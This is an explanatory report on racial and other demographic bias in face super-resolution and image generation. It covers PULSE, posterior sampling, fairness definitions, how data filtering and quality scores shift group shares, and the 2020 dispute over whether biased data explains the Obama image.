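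### Why the best guess is always a dog

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, explain this with cats and dogs. Suppose that 80 percent of the animals are dogs. Suppose also that the small images are so poor that even the most catlike one is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. Bayes' rule combines these facts by multiplying odds:

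odds of dog to cat, given the image = (share of dogs ÷ share of cats) × (likelihood of the image from a dog ÷ likelihood from a cat)

For the most catlike image, this is (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (1 ÷ 2) = 2, so the animal still has a two-thirds probability of being a dog. The probability is higher for every other image. A method that tries to be right as often as possible will therefore always produce a dog, making it right 80 percent of the time but wrong about every cat.

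The imbalance in FFHQ is much greater. By the crowd workers' labels, it has 69 white faces for every 4 Black ones, or about 17 to 1. The pixels must therefore favour a Black face by more than 17 to 1 for it to be more likely than a white one. If they favour it by 10 to 1, which is fairly strong evidence, the probability of a Black face is still only 10 ÷ (10 + 17.25), or 37 percent, so the best guess is a white face.

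This threshold depends on how many Black faces FFHQ contains, which is disputed. Huber's classifier labelled 66.9 percent of the faces white and 10.7 percent Black, which lowers the threshold to about 6 to 1. The same pixels would then make a Black face the better guess, with a probability of 62 percent. A small image of a very dark face in good light might exceed either threshold, so the argument does not predict that every Black face will be reconstructed as white.

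Posterior sampling, an alternative to the best guess, picks an answer at random, choosing each with its probability given the small image. In the 37 percent example, it would return a Black face 37 times in 100. This gives the minority its share but loses some accuracy. If the images contained no information about the species, always answering "dog" would be right 80 percent of the time, while sampling would be right only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

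### How PULSE can favour the majority without calculating probabilities

PULSE's loss has one term for how well a face matches the input and another that keeps the 18 vectors similar. It has no term that rewards common faces over rare ones, and every point on the sphere it searches counts as equally probable, so PULSE does not search for the most probable face. If a Black face and a white face match the pixels equally well and their vectors are equally similar, both get the same loss.

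The search uses gradient descent, which starts from one random point on the sphere and moves downhill toward a match that may be close by. The survey *GAN Inversion* describes this kind of search as highly nonconvex, meaning that the loss has many separate valleys, and notes that the result depends strongly on the starting point. If the search instead returned all the matching points equally often, it would come close to posterior sampling, because common kinds of face take up more of the sphere.

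Most starting points are white faces. If StyleGAN's output has the same make-up as FFHQ, about 17 of every 18 starting faces that look either Black or white will look white. To match a dark input, the search can darken the skin, but it can also dim the light or lower the hairline, and it may find a match before the face looks Black to viewers. If half of all the faces that match an input are Black, posterior sampling would return a Black face half the time, while a search that never left the racial category it started in would do so only about one time in 18.

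The average face may also attract the search. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) compares searches that start from a random latent vector with searches that start from the average one. For photographs of faces, starting from the average gave a much closer match, and the search ended nearer to the average. For pictures of other things, such as dogs, a random start worked better. The researchers concluded that faces form a single cluster around the average. PULSE uses random starts, but the average is closer to the majority's faces, so anything that draws the search toward it will disadvantage the minority.

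PULSE's use of 18 vectors could reduce the variety of faces it produces. In the usual setting the vectors start out independent, so when a feature depends on several layers, their contributions partly cancel out. If four layers contribute equally, the feature varies half as much as it would with one shared vector, which is equivalent to truncation at ψ = 0.5. The cross loss then pulls the vectors together, which may restore the lost variety. This explanation is a conjecture based on the geometry, not on an experiment.

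### The cats-and-dogs experiment

Jalal and colleagues trained three StyleGAN2 generators on photographs of animal faces from the AFHQ dataset. Cats made up 20 percent of one training set, 50 percent of another and 80 percent of the third. For each generator, the team assembled test photographs in the same proportions and shrank them to between 1 by 1 and 8 by 8 pixels. They enlarged these with PULSE and with posterior sampling, then used a classifier to count how many results showed the wrong species.

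The table shows the errors for the generator trained on 20 percent cats, with 125 cats and 500 dogs in the test.

| Input size | PULSE: cats wrong | PULSE: dogs wrong | Posterior sampling: cats wrong | Posterior sampling: dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 113 | 58 | 102 | 106 |
| 2 × 2 | 104 | 44 | 97 | 81 |
| 4 × 4 | 110 | 25 | 94 | 110 |
| 8 × 8 | 101 | 10 | 70 | 59 |

At 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE turned 81 percent of the cats into dogs and 2 percent of the dogs into cats. Posterior sampling made about the same number of mistakes in each direction. PULSE made fewer mistakes overall, 111 against 129, as expected from the Bayes argument. Neither total is impressive, since always returning a dog would have produced 125 mistakes.

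Larger inputs helped PULSE mostly with dogs. From the smallest input size to the largest, its errors on dogs fell from 58 to 10, while its errors on cats fell only from 113 to 101.

When the generator was trained on 80 percent cats, the bias reversed and became stronger. At 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE got 1 of 500 cats and 123 of 125 dogs wrong, while posterior sampling got 71 cats and 94 dogs wrong. PULSE therefore favours whichever animal is in the majority, so its bias is not simply due to dogs being easier to generate.

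The single-pixel results show that the starting point cannot fully explain the bias. One pixel gives almost no information about the species, so a search that kept the species it started with should return the minority about as often as the generator does. Instead, only 11 percent of PULSE's outputs were cats with the 20 percent cat generator, and all 625 were cats with the 80 percent cat generator. Something in the search must pull it toward the majority, though the experiment does not identify what.

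Jalal and colleagues also ran a test that could distinguish a faulty search from gaps in the generator. They drew 200 images from the 20 percent cat generator, which produced 60 cats and 140 dogs, then shrank them to 8 by 8 pixels and tried to enlarge them again. PULSE got 48 of the cats and 4 of the dogs wrong. With 200 images from the other unbalanced generator, it got all 47 dogs and 1 of the 153 cats wrong. Posterior sampling got 8 of those dogs and 4 of the cats wrong.

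Both generators produced their minority species slightly more often than it appeared in the training data, so mode collapse had not removed it. Every small image also had a perfect match of the right species, since the generator had made the full-size original, but PULSE still usually returned the majority species.

With the balanced generator, PULSE's errors were split much more evenly between cats and dogs. At 8 by 8 pixels, it got 160 of 500 cats and 179 of 500 dogs wrong. A large gap remained only with single-pixel inputs, where it got 319 cats and 183 dogs wrong.

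Cats and dogs are a simplified stand-in for people. In *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024) object that such tests offer limited insight into fairness between groups of people, where the differences are often subtle. The numbers can't be assumed to hold for race. The generators were also StyleGAN2 models, whereas PULSE used StyleGAN for Obama. But the experiment shows that PULSE's search can turn a four-to-one majority into a near-total one.

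### The PULSE team's tests and Klingemann's faces

Menon and colleagues looked for a fault in PULSE's search and concluded that there probably wasn't one. Changing the radius of the sphere it searches made no visible difference, so faces of colour are unlikely to lie at an unusual distance from the origin. But they could still occupy a small range of directions, and would then cover only a small share of a sphere of any radius.

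Repeated random starts had made no difference either, but the team does not report how many attempts it made, and the number matters. If 4 percent of starting faces look Black and the search never changes that, the chance of getting at least one Black face in n attempts is

1 − 0.96ⁿ

This comes to 18 percent for 5 attempts, 50 percent for 17 and 95 percent for 74. The cat results suggest that PULSE may need even more, because it returned the minority less often than its generator did.

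PULSE's success rate on FairFace was 79.2 percent for Black faces, 83.4 percent for white faces and 90.2 percent for Latino faces. These differences do not explain the bias. If PULSE returned white faces because it had trouble matching people of colour, its success rate should have been highest for white faces.

Differences of a few points may well be due to chance. Success rates on photographs from the same dataset were 91.4 percent for women and 88.6 percent for men, both above the 86 percent average of the seven racial groups.

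Menon and colleagues concluded that the bias came from StyleGAN, where "more of the prior density may be dedicated to white faces", meaning that white faces may take up more of the latent space. They expected any other program built on StyleGAN to have the same bias.

Klingemann wrote on Twitter that he got more varied faces by starting the gradient descent from different random locations. This seems to contradict the team's repeated starts, a nearly identical experiment with the opposite result. Klingemann may have posted only the most varied faces, and he warned The Verge against judging an algorithm from a few samples.

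Klingemann may also have searched the larger space in which the 18 vectors can vary freely. It is unclear from The Verge's account which space he used. Menon and colleagues mention reports of more diverse faces in the larger space, but reply that finding a face there does not mean StyleGAN would ever generate it on its own.

Klingemann said that millions of faces probably reduce to the same pixels and that all of them are "equally 'correct'". They match the pixels equally well, but some are more probable than others, and a program that returns only one face needs a rule for choosing it.

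The cats-and-dogs experiment suggests that Klingemann and the PULSE team were each partly right, because the strong bias appeared only when PULSE searched an unbalanced generator. Using a balanced generator removed most of the bias, and so did replacing PULSE's search with posterior sampling on the same unbalanced generators.

### How posterior sampling works

Posterior sampling is easy to define but hard to carry out, because no one can list all the images that fit an input and calculate their probabilities. Jalal and colleagues approximate it with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with random noise added at every step:

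x_{t+1} = x_t + γ_t ∇ log p(x_t | y) + √(2γ_t) ξ_t

Here x_t is the image at step t, y is the small input, γ_t is the step size and ξ_t is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient ∇ log p(x_t | y) points in the direction in which the image becomes more probable given the input. It has two parts:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + Aᵀ(y − Ax)/σ²

The first part, called the score, makes the image look more like the training images, and the second makes it match the input more closely. A is the shrinking operation, and σ sets how much mismatch the method allows.

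Without the noise, the image would move to a nearby peak of probability and stay there, much as PULSE settles into a nearby local minimum of its loss. The noise lets it move from one peak to another. Over a long enough run with small enough steps, the time it spends in each region is proportional to that region's probability, wherever it started. If images of dogs have 80 percent of the posterior probability for some input, about 80 percent of runs will end with a dog.

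In practice the image can take far too long to cross between peaks. Jalal and colleagues therefore start with a large σ, which makes the match with the input loose and lets the image change freely, and then gradually reduce it. For StyleGAN2, they apply the method to the latent vector z and all the random noise inputs n_i instead of the pixels. With m for the number of values in the small image, the quantity to climb is

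log p(z, n | y) = −m‖y − AG(z, n)‖²/(2σ²) − ‖z‖²/2 − Σ‖n_i‖²/2 + constant

The term ‖z‖²/2 is the penalty that Menon and colleagues rejected because it pulls vectors toward the origin. It does no harm with Langevin dynamics, because the added noise pushes the vector back outward and keeps its length near the usual √512. A run takes 1,500 steps, compared with 100 for PULSE.

For human faces, Jalal and colleagues used a different generator, NCSNv2, which was designed for Langevin dynamics. Their examples include the Obama photograph and four FFHQ faces chosen to compare ethnicities, all shrunk by a factor of 32. Posterior sampling preserved the people's features better than PULSE, but PULSE used StyleGAN2, so part of the improvement may come from the generator.

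In its face experiment, the team classified 500 FFHQ faces as children or adults, with or without glasses, but not by race. Ten children without glasses were reconstructed as adults without glasses, and ten adults without glasses as children without glasses. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) did measure race in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*. They found that posterior sampling was the least affected by unbalanced training data, though the images it produced tended to be blurry.

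Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, proved that no efficient method can reliably generate random images that fit a measurement for every possible set of images. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They built cases in which generating random images is fast but generating ones that fit a measurement takes impractically long. Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, call the distribution used in that proof bizarre and expect real images to behave much better. They proved that a version of Langevin dynamics works efficiently if it starts from a rough estimate of the image and the distribution around that estimate has a simple enough shape.

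A method described as a posterior sampler may still favour the majority if it only approximates the posterior. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) examines DPS, a common method for diffusion models, on simple distributions where the correct posterior is known. In one case, the correct posterior had two large peaks and a small one. DPS missed the small peak entirely and gave too much weight to the largest.

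### Three definitions of fairness

Jalal and colleagues propose several definitions of fairness for image reconstruction. In most work on fairness, a decision such as a loan approval should not depend on a person's group. In super-resolution, the output should preserve the person's group, so the usual definitions do not apply directly.

*Representation demographic parity* requires the same success rate for every group. If 90 percent of white people come back as white, 90 percent of Black people should come back as Black. For an original x*, a reconstruction x̂ and groups c_i and c_j, this means

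P(x̂ in c_i | x* in c_i) = P(x̂ in c_j | x* in c_j)

*Proportional representation* requires the output as a whole to have the same make-up as the originals:

P(x̂ in c_i) = P(x* in c_i)

Both sound reasonable, but they conflict whenever one group has a majority and the small images do not fully reveal who belongs to it. Take 80 percent dogs and 20 percent cats, and suppose a method gets a share α of each species right. The share of dogs in its output is

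0.8α + 0.2(1 − α) = 0.2 + 0.6α

At α = 0.9, dogs make up 74 percent of the output instead of 80. With equal error rates, the larger group loses more members than it gains, so its share shrinks. The share of dogs stays at 80 percent only if α is 1, meaning the method never makes a mistake.

Whether success rates are equal also depends on how people are grouped. Suppose a method gets the category right for 80 percent of white, South Asian and East Asian people, but reconstructs 10 percent of each Asian group as the other. If South and East Asians count as one group, the success rate for Asians is 90 percent while the rate for white people is still 80 percent, so the same results no longer count as fair. Jalal and colleagues proved that only perfect reconstruction can satisfy representation demographic parity for every possible grouping.

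*Conditional proportional representation* applies the proportional rule to each small image separately:

P(x̂ in c_i | y) = P(x* in c_i | y)

If 37 percent of the people who could have produced a given small image are Black, 37 percent of its reconstructions should show Black people. A method that meets this requirement has to use randomness, so a user who dislikes the result can run it again. Averaging over all inputs shows that the requirement also implies ordinary proportional representation.

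Posterior sampling satisfies this definition for every grouping at once, without racial labels. It is the only method that does, because any method that gives every possible set of images the correct probability for an input is, by definition, sampling from the posterior distribution. Jalal and colleagues value this property because racial categories are ambiguous and whoever chooses them has power over the result.

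Posterior sampling also makes errors between any two groups equally common in both directions. Given the low-resolution image, the original and the reconstruction are like two independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change the probability of the pair. Across all users, the number of Black people reconstructed as white should therefore equal the number of white people reconstructed as Black.

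### The minority still has the higher error rate

The same number of errors gives a smaller group a higher error rate. Suppose a system has 6,900 white and 400 Black users, the ratio in FFHQ. If 100 people in each group are reconstructed as the other, the error rate is 1.4 percent for white users and 25 percent for Black users. In the cat experiment at 8 by 8 pixels, posterior sampling got 56 percent of cats wrong and 12 percent of dogs. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that their definition treats individuals equally and conflicts with the view that historically oppressed minorities deserve particular attention.

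Posterior sampling can equalise the success rates if developers change the weight of each group in the generator's distribution. Equal weights are enough for two groups. Jalal and colleagues proved that suitable weights always exist for more groups, but they may be unequal. In the balanced cat experiment, posterior sampling got 24 percent of cats and 29 percent of dogs wrong at 8 by 8 pixels, which was much better for cats and worse for dogs than with the 20 percent generator. Reweighting also requires developers to choose the groups and label the images, which posterior sampling otherwise avoids.

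None of these definitions depends on how good the reconstructions look. Ohayon and colleagues describe a program that returns the same dog picture for every dog but varied, excellent pictures for cats. If the small images always reveal the species, this program satisfies all three definitions. The example works only because the groups are so broad. A single picture can count as a group, and a method that satisfies conditional proportional representation for every grouping could not return the same dog every time.

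Ohayon and colleagues propose instead comparing each group's whole set of real images with its whole set of reconstructions, using a statistical distance that reflects both quality and variety. They call a method fair if this distance is the same for every group. They tested several face super-resolution methods on artificial portraits of young and old people, both Asian and non-Asian. When the inputs were shrunk by a factor of 32, almost no old person of either ethnicity was reconstructed in the correct category, so the two old groups counted as equally treated under representation demographic parity. But the statistical distance was larger for old Asian people, and a separate check confirmed that the methods preserved their ethnicity less often.

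Even exact posterior sampling can leave one group's reconstructions much further from the real images than another's, as Ohayon and colleagues show in a simple mathematical example. They also prove that when shrinking the images makes two groups overlap more than they did in the originals, no method can reproduce both groups perfectly.

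## Does higher image quality reduce the bias?

PULSE can return only faces that StyleGAN learned to make from photographs, so its bias depends partly on those photographs. "High-quality data" can mean high resolution, clean and well-lit pictures, accurate labels, or balanced coverage of different groups. Only balanced coverage directly changes the share of people of colour that a generator learns from. Selecting images for sharpness or cleanliness can lower that share.

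### What FFHQ's quality consists of

Generators copy the flaws in their training images, so Karras and colleagues had good reason to want clean photographs. When they trained StyleGAN on pictures of bedrooms, its output showed the same compression artifacts as the pictures. They describe FFHQ, which they filtered for quality, as vastly more varied in age and ethnicity than CelebA-HQ, but they give no figures for ethnicity and mention no target for any group.

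NVIDIA also offers FFHQ as thumbnails of 128 by 128 pixels. These show the same 70,000 faces as the full-size images, so the share of Black faces is the same in both. Higher resolution gives the generator more information about pores and hair but adds no people. Maluleke and colleagues' FairFace generators reproduced the racial make-up of their training sets at only 128 by 128 pixels, so low resolution does not seem to cause a loss of minority faces that sharper photographs could repair. (A sharper input is a different matter, because extra pixels there show more of the actual person.)

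Lighting is more plausibly connected with skin colour, as GANFIT's shaded training textures showed. Karras and colleagues count varied lighting among FFHQ's merits, but StyleGAN also learns from it to generate dimly lit, light-skinned faces that can match a photograph of a dark-skinned person. Training only on brightly lit faces might prevent some of these errors, but the generator would then have trouble matching photographs taken in dim rooms.

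StyleGAN trains on photographs alone, so accurate labels can't help it. They are useful for counting or balancing the groups in a dataset, and for training text-to-image generators, which learn from captions.

### How a strict cut-off magnifies a small difference

Filtering software usually gives each image a score and keeps those above a cut-off. Suppose that scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a minority group makes up 4 percent of the photographs and scores half a point lower on average. A cut-off that keeps half of the majority's photographs keeps 31 percent of the minority's, so the minority's share of the dataset falls from 4 to 2.5 percent. A stricter cut-off that keeps 10 percent of the majority's photographs keeps 3.7 percent of the minority's, and the minority's share falls to 1.5 percent.

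NVIDIA kept about 15 percent of the photographs in CelebA for CelebA-HQ, a fairly strict selection. For FFHQ, Karras and colleagues do not name the automatic filters or say how many photographs they removed, so their paper does not show whether the filters changed the racial mix.

Some measures of face image quality give darker skin lower scores, while others do not. Software uses such measures to check the portraits that people upload for identity documents. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested all the measures in ISO/IEC 29794-5, an international standard for face images. It compared the scores of 921 people from three datasets, with each person's skin tone rated on the Monk scale.

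The overall quality score did not differ noticeably between skin tones, and neither did most measures of single features, such as the evenness of the lighting. Darker skin did score lower on average brightness and on dynamic range, the spread between dark and light values. Kabbani and colleagues judged this from plots of the scores and did not estimate how many people a given cut-off would exclude. A filter based on the overall score might not change the mix of skin tones, but one that selects "well-exposed" faces by their brightness would remove dark-skinned people first.

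### Filters for images from the web

Text-to-image generators learn from hundreds of millions of web images or more, too many for people to check, so their developers rely on automatic filters. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 account of how the company prepared the data for its image generator, gives an early measurement of the side effects. For safety, OpenAI filtered out violent and sexual images and set the filters to miss as few as possible. The filters discarded about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the discarded images were harmless.

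The word "woman" became 14 percent less frequent in the captions, and "man" 6 percent. OpenAI also trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more men than women, and the filtered copy produced almost only men. The company suspected that its data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters themselves might be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same two explanations.

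The change in the captions looks too small to explain the change in the pictures. If the captions had mentioned men and women equally often before filtering, the filters would have lowered women's share only from 50 to 48 percent. The filters may have removed more pictures of women in some categories than in others, or the generator may have exaggerated the shift. OpenAI gives no counts for the "ceo" images.

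To correct the shift, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and gave each remaining image the weight

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80 percent probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so it counts four times in training. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1 percent each. The method restores the proportions of the unfiltered data, including any existing imbalance. It cannot recover the variety of the discarded images because it only repeats those that remain.

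In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined a filter that developers use in practice to select for quality. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI network that scores how well a caption matches its image, so "quality" here is closest to accurate labelling. They applied the filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for building datasets, and kept the best-scoring 30 percent, as the benchmark's creators had done.

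They then ran Amazon's face analysis software on a random sample and studied about 11,000 images with a single face. There were 42.1 percent more male than female faces before filtering and 63.9 percent more after, so the female share fell from 41 to 38 percent. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because a group that was already underrepresented lost a larger share of its images.

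The results for race do not follow that pattern. The team used CLIP to sort the same faces by their similarity to portraits of people who had stated their own race. The filter removed Asian faces most often, followed by white, Latino and Black faces in that order. This slightly raised the Black share, but white faces were the majority both before and after filtering. Software assigned all these labels, and Hong and colleagues caution that the differences may reflect which websites have good captions rather than how CLIP treats a face.

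The filter had a stronger effect on language and place. It kept 48 percent of the pairs with English captions, compared with 30 percent overall, and it kept less from websites in non-Western countries. This is to be expected, because CLIP learned from English captions. The loss is easy to miss if the tests also favour English and Western content. According to *FineVision* (2025), a paper on training data for vision-language models, Pouget and colleagues found that keeping only English captions raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but made a model worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

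### Filters for beauty

The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on images filtered by the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5, but only about 625,000 of these, or one in 1,900, scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for "high-quality" images. With so few images selected, even a slight bias in the scores could have a large effect.

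*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew et al., 2026) compared the captions of images that scored above and below 6.5. Captions that mentioned women were more likely than average to be in the top group, and those that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Captions that mentioned Asian or African people were more likely to be in the top group than those that mentioned European, Caucasian or Latino people. However, captions seldom say that someone is white, so this does not show that the filter favours Black or Asian faces.

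A narrow group of people rated the images used to train the predictor. About 60 percent were photographs from an English-language competition website, scored by the site's members. Most of the rest were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and 18 volunteers rated the remainder. LAION's founder chose the mixture largely by personal taste, as Taylor and colleagues found from a video in which the founder explains the work.

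The predictor also gives higher scores to realistic two-dimensional pictures. Of 6,191 images in the Metropolitan Museum of Art's department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, none scored 6 or more, compared with 483 of 2,289 in the European paintings department. Part of the gap must come from the medium, since only 12 of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects reached that score.

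### When a generator optimises for quality

Quality scores can also guide a generator directly. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with three fast text-to-image generators. They first searched for random inputs that produced, for instance, an Asian woman from the neutral prompt "A photo of a doctor". They then used gradient ascent to adjust the input and raise the picture's score, much as PULSE adjusts its latent vector. Software compared each face with portraits of people who had stated their race.

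Two of the scores, HPS and ImageReward, come from networks trained on people's rankings of generated images. Optimising for HPS turned 89.2 percent of the non-white people white, compared with 76.1 percent for ImageReward and 36.2 percent for CLIP, while white people almost always stayed white.

The scores themselves must account for much of the shift, so it can't all be due to the generators drifting back to the kind of person they usually produce for a neutral prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this by also running the optimisation in reverse, toward lower scores. Non-white people then mostly stayed non-white, and with HPS and ImageReward some people of other races became Black.

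Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, got a different result by changing only skin lightness. Xu took 210 real faces from FairFace and made the skin up to 15 points lighter or darker, slightly more than the average gap that Howard and colleagues measured between Black and White volunteers. Two of the four scores tested, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore, fell whether the skin was made lighter or darker. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered them by about as much. These scores therefore seem to penalise altered photographs more than any particular skin tone.

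Xu also ran the test on 54 faces from an image generator and measured how far the skin tone shifted when software picked the highest-scoring of four candidates. The table gives the shift in degrees of ITA, where negative values mean a shift towards darker skin.

| Score | Generated faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −26.1 | +0.2* |
| PickScore | −5.2 | −3.2 |
| HPS | −14.3 | +4.3 |
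| ImageReward | −0.2* | −1.3* |

*Not statistically significant.

Generated faces alone would have made LAION-Aesthetics appear to favour dark skin strongly. Xu attributes this mainly to other differences in how the generator draws light-skinned and dark-skinned people, such as lighting.

These findings are compatible with Abdel Magid's, because perceived race also depends on hair and facial features. HPS and ImageReward scores varied only slightly with skin lightness in Xu's real photographs, yet they shifted generated people toward white faces, and features other than skin colour may drive that shift. Abdel Magid and colleagues used only generated images, so the size of the effect may differ in photographs. Generated images are still the relevant case for a developer who uses such a score to improve a generator's output.

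### Few dark tones even in datasets made for fairness

Collecting images with fairness in mind does not guarantee a full range of skin tones either. Matias and colleagues ran their classifier, SkinToneNet, on several widely used face datasets, including CelebA, VGGFace2 and IMDB Faces, and found that most were skewed toward light skin. FairFace and FACET, which Meta released in 2023 for fairness testing, had a reasonable share of tones 3, 4 and 5 on the Monk scale. None of the datasets had many faces in the darker half of the scale, tones 6 to 10, and the lightest tone was also rare.

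FairFace is balanced by race, so this result shows that racial balance is a poor guide to the distribution of skin tones. Matias and colleagues treat an equal number of faces in each of the ten tones as the ideal, which would put half of all faces in tones 6 to 10. That is a sensible target for a test that must work equally well for every tone, but it doesn't describe any particular population.

The audit also depends on the classifier's accuracy. On FACET, SkinToneNet matched the annotators' tone 27 percent of the time and came within one step of it 70 percent of the time. Strong light may also have caused the audit to undercount dark-skinned people. FairFace does contain dark-skinned people, because it was one of the two main sources of dark tones for the team's own dataset.

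### FHIBE and the difference between testing and training

Sony AI took the more expensive approach of paying people for their pictures. Its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in 2025, contains 10,318 images of more than 1,900 people from over 80 countries and territories, according to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*. The participants agreed to the use of their images. NVIDIA did not ask the people pictured in FFHQ for consent, but it lets people search for their photographs and request their removal.

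FHIBE's participants also described themselves, and Nature Asia reports that the dataset has more of this self-reported information than others. To test face super-resolution, researchers could shrink the photographs, run PULSE on them and compare the results with the participants' self-reported backgrounds instead of relying on classifier labels for the originals. They would still need viewers or software to judge the perceived race of the output.

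AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) describes FHIBE as a dataset for evaluating bias across many computer vision tasks. Xiang leads the project and also helped develop the hue-angle measure of skin colour. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* lists face detection, pose estimation and vision-language tasks, and stresses finding bias before a product is released. The licences of two other test sets, FACET and Casual Conversations v2, explicitly forbid training models on them.

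Even without such a ban, a good test set may make a poor training set for a generator. FHIBE has about a seventh as many images as FFHQ, with an average of five per person, so a generator would be trained on fewer than 2,000 different people. Someone who agrees to have software tested on their face has also not necessarily agreed to its use in generating new faces.

Testing a model and training a generator also require different proportions of each group. A test needs enough people in every group to measure its error rate. With 100 people and a success rate of 80 percent, the margin of error is still about 8 percentage points, so it makes sense to include small groups at well above their share of the population. A generator trained on the same images would reproduce those proportions in its output. Once a generator has trained on the test images, good results on them are also no longer evidence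 that it works for other people.

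## Does balanced training data reduce the bias?

Training on balanced photographs reduces racial errors in face super-resolution, but some methods improve more than others, and PULSE is among those that improve least. The researchers who argued about the Obama picture in June 2020 had few measurements to rely on.

### The 2020 dispute about data

On 21 June 2020, the day after the Obama picture appeared, LeCun wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He blamed FFHQ's white majority and predicted that if someone trained the same system on photographs from Senegal, "everyone will look African". He recommended showing the network every category of face equally often during training. Andrey Kurenkov's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), in The Gradient, collects these posts and many of the replies.

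Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." According to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* (2020), Gebru had just given a conference tutorial arguing that fairness also concerns society and the ways people use a technology. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, told The Verge that it was negligent not to test PULSE on people of colour. Raji also objected to LeCun's remark that bias matters far more in a product than in an academic paper, arguing that research sets the norms for engineers. These objections hold whether or not balanced photographs would have changed the Obama picture, since a developer could balance a dataset and still not test the result.

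The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg replied that a completely unbiased dataset is practically impossible and that systems often amplify whatever bias remains. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that even a network trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, but might make more people look Black if it minimised absolute error.

That example probably works the other way round. Suppose a skin pixel has a brightness of 0.6 in 80 percent of the possible originals and 0.3 in the rest. The best guess under squared error is the mean, 0.54, and under absolute error it is the median, 0.60, which is lighter. But El Mhamdi's wider point, that design choices also cause bias, does not depend on the example.

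"Balanced" can mean matching a population or giving each category an equal share. The Verge noted that a dataset matching the population of the United Kingdom would be mostly white. LeCun's proposal of equal shares avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose the categories. Alex Rubinsteyn replied to LeCun that equalising the categories is itself an algorithmic choice.

On 22 June, LeCun posted a 17-tweet thread saying he had never meant that data was the only cause. He listed five causes of bias: the data, the features designers choose, the model's architecture, the training objective, and how people deploy the system. He still maintained that PULSE's bias came from the data.

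The later cats-and-dogs experiment supports his prediction about Senegal, since PULSE favoured whichever animal was in the majority. But it also counts against his claim about PULSE, because posterior sampling showed much less bias with the same generators.

*Image Resolution in Black and White* reported in 2020 that the PULSE team had already trained its system on a more diverse dataset and that the system reproduced race correctly 79 to 90 percent of the time. This appears to misread PULSE's success rates on FairFace. Those rates cover the same range, but they measure how often PULSE generated a face that matched the low-resolution input when downscaled, whatever the face's race.

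### Five methods trained on two sets of faces

Laszkiewicz and colleagues came closest to testing LeCun's remedy. They trained five super-resolution methods on FairFace, which has about 87,000 training photographs in seven racial categories of roughly equal size. They also trained the same methods on UnfairFace, which consists of about 20,000 of those photographs chosen to match the racial make-up of CelebA. More than 80 percent of UnfairFace is white. Southeast Asian people, the rarest group, make up 0.05 percent, or about ten photographs.

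The team had to retrain everything because models already trained on FFHQ or CelebA gave poor results on FairFace, whose photographs have different crops and camera angles. The five methods work as follows:

- **PULSE** runs its usual search, but with a StyleGAN2 generator.
- **pSp** (Pixel2Style2Pixel) uses the same generator but replaces the search with an encoder, a network that learns to convert a small image directly into latent vectors. It always returns the same face for the same input.
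- **fair-pSp** changes how the encoder learns. It resamples the training photographs to even out the groups, pushes the latent vectors of different groups apart, and adds a penalty when a classifier assigns the output to the wrong group.
- **Posterior sampling** is the method of Jalal and colleagues, with the type of generator they used for human faces.
- **DDRM** (denoising diffusion restoration models) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. It separates what the small image determines from what shrinking removed, and lets the diffusion model fill in the rest in about 20 steps.

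The team tested the methods on 1,400 photographs, 200 from each racial category, after shrinking them to 16 by 16 pixels. Each method enlarged the photographs to 128 by 128, and a classifier assigned every output to a racial category. An output counted as an error if its category differed from the original's.

The table also shows how uneven the categories were in the output as a whole. If p_j is the share of outputs in category j, the imbalance is

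7 × Σ (p_j − 1/7)²

This is 0 when all seven categories are equally common and 6 when every output falls into one of them.

| Method | Race errors, UnfairFace | Race errors, FairFace | Output imbalance, UnfairFace | Output imbalance, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| pSp | 56% | 37% | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| fair-pSp | 46% | 30% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
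| DDRM | 68% | 36% | 1.49 | 0.04 |

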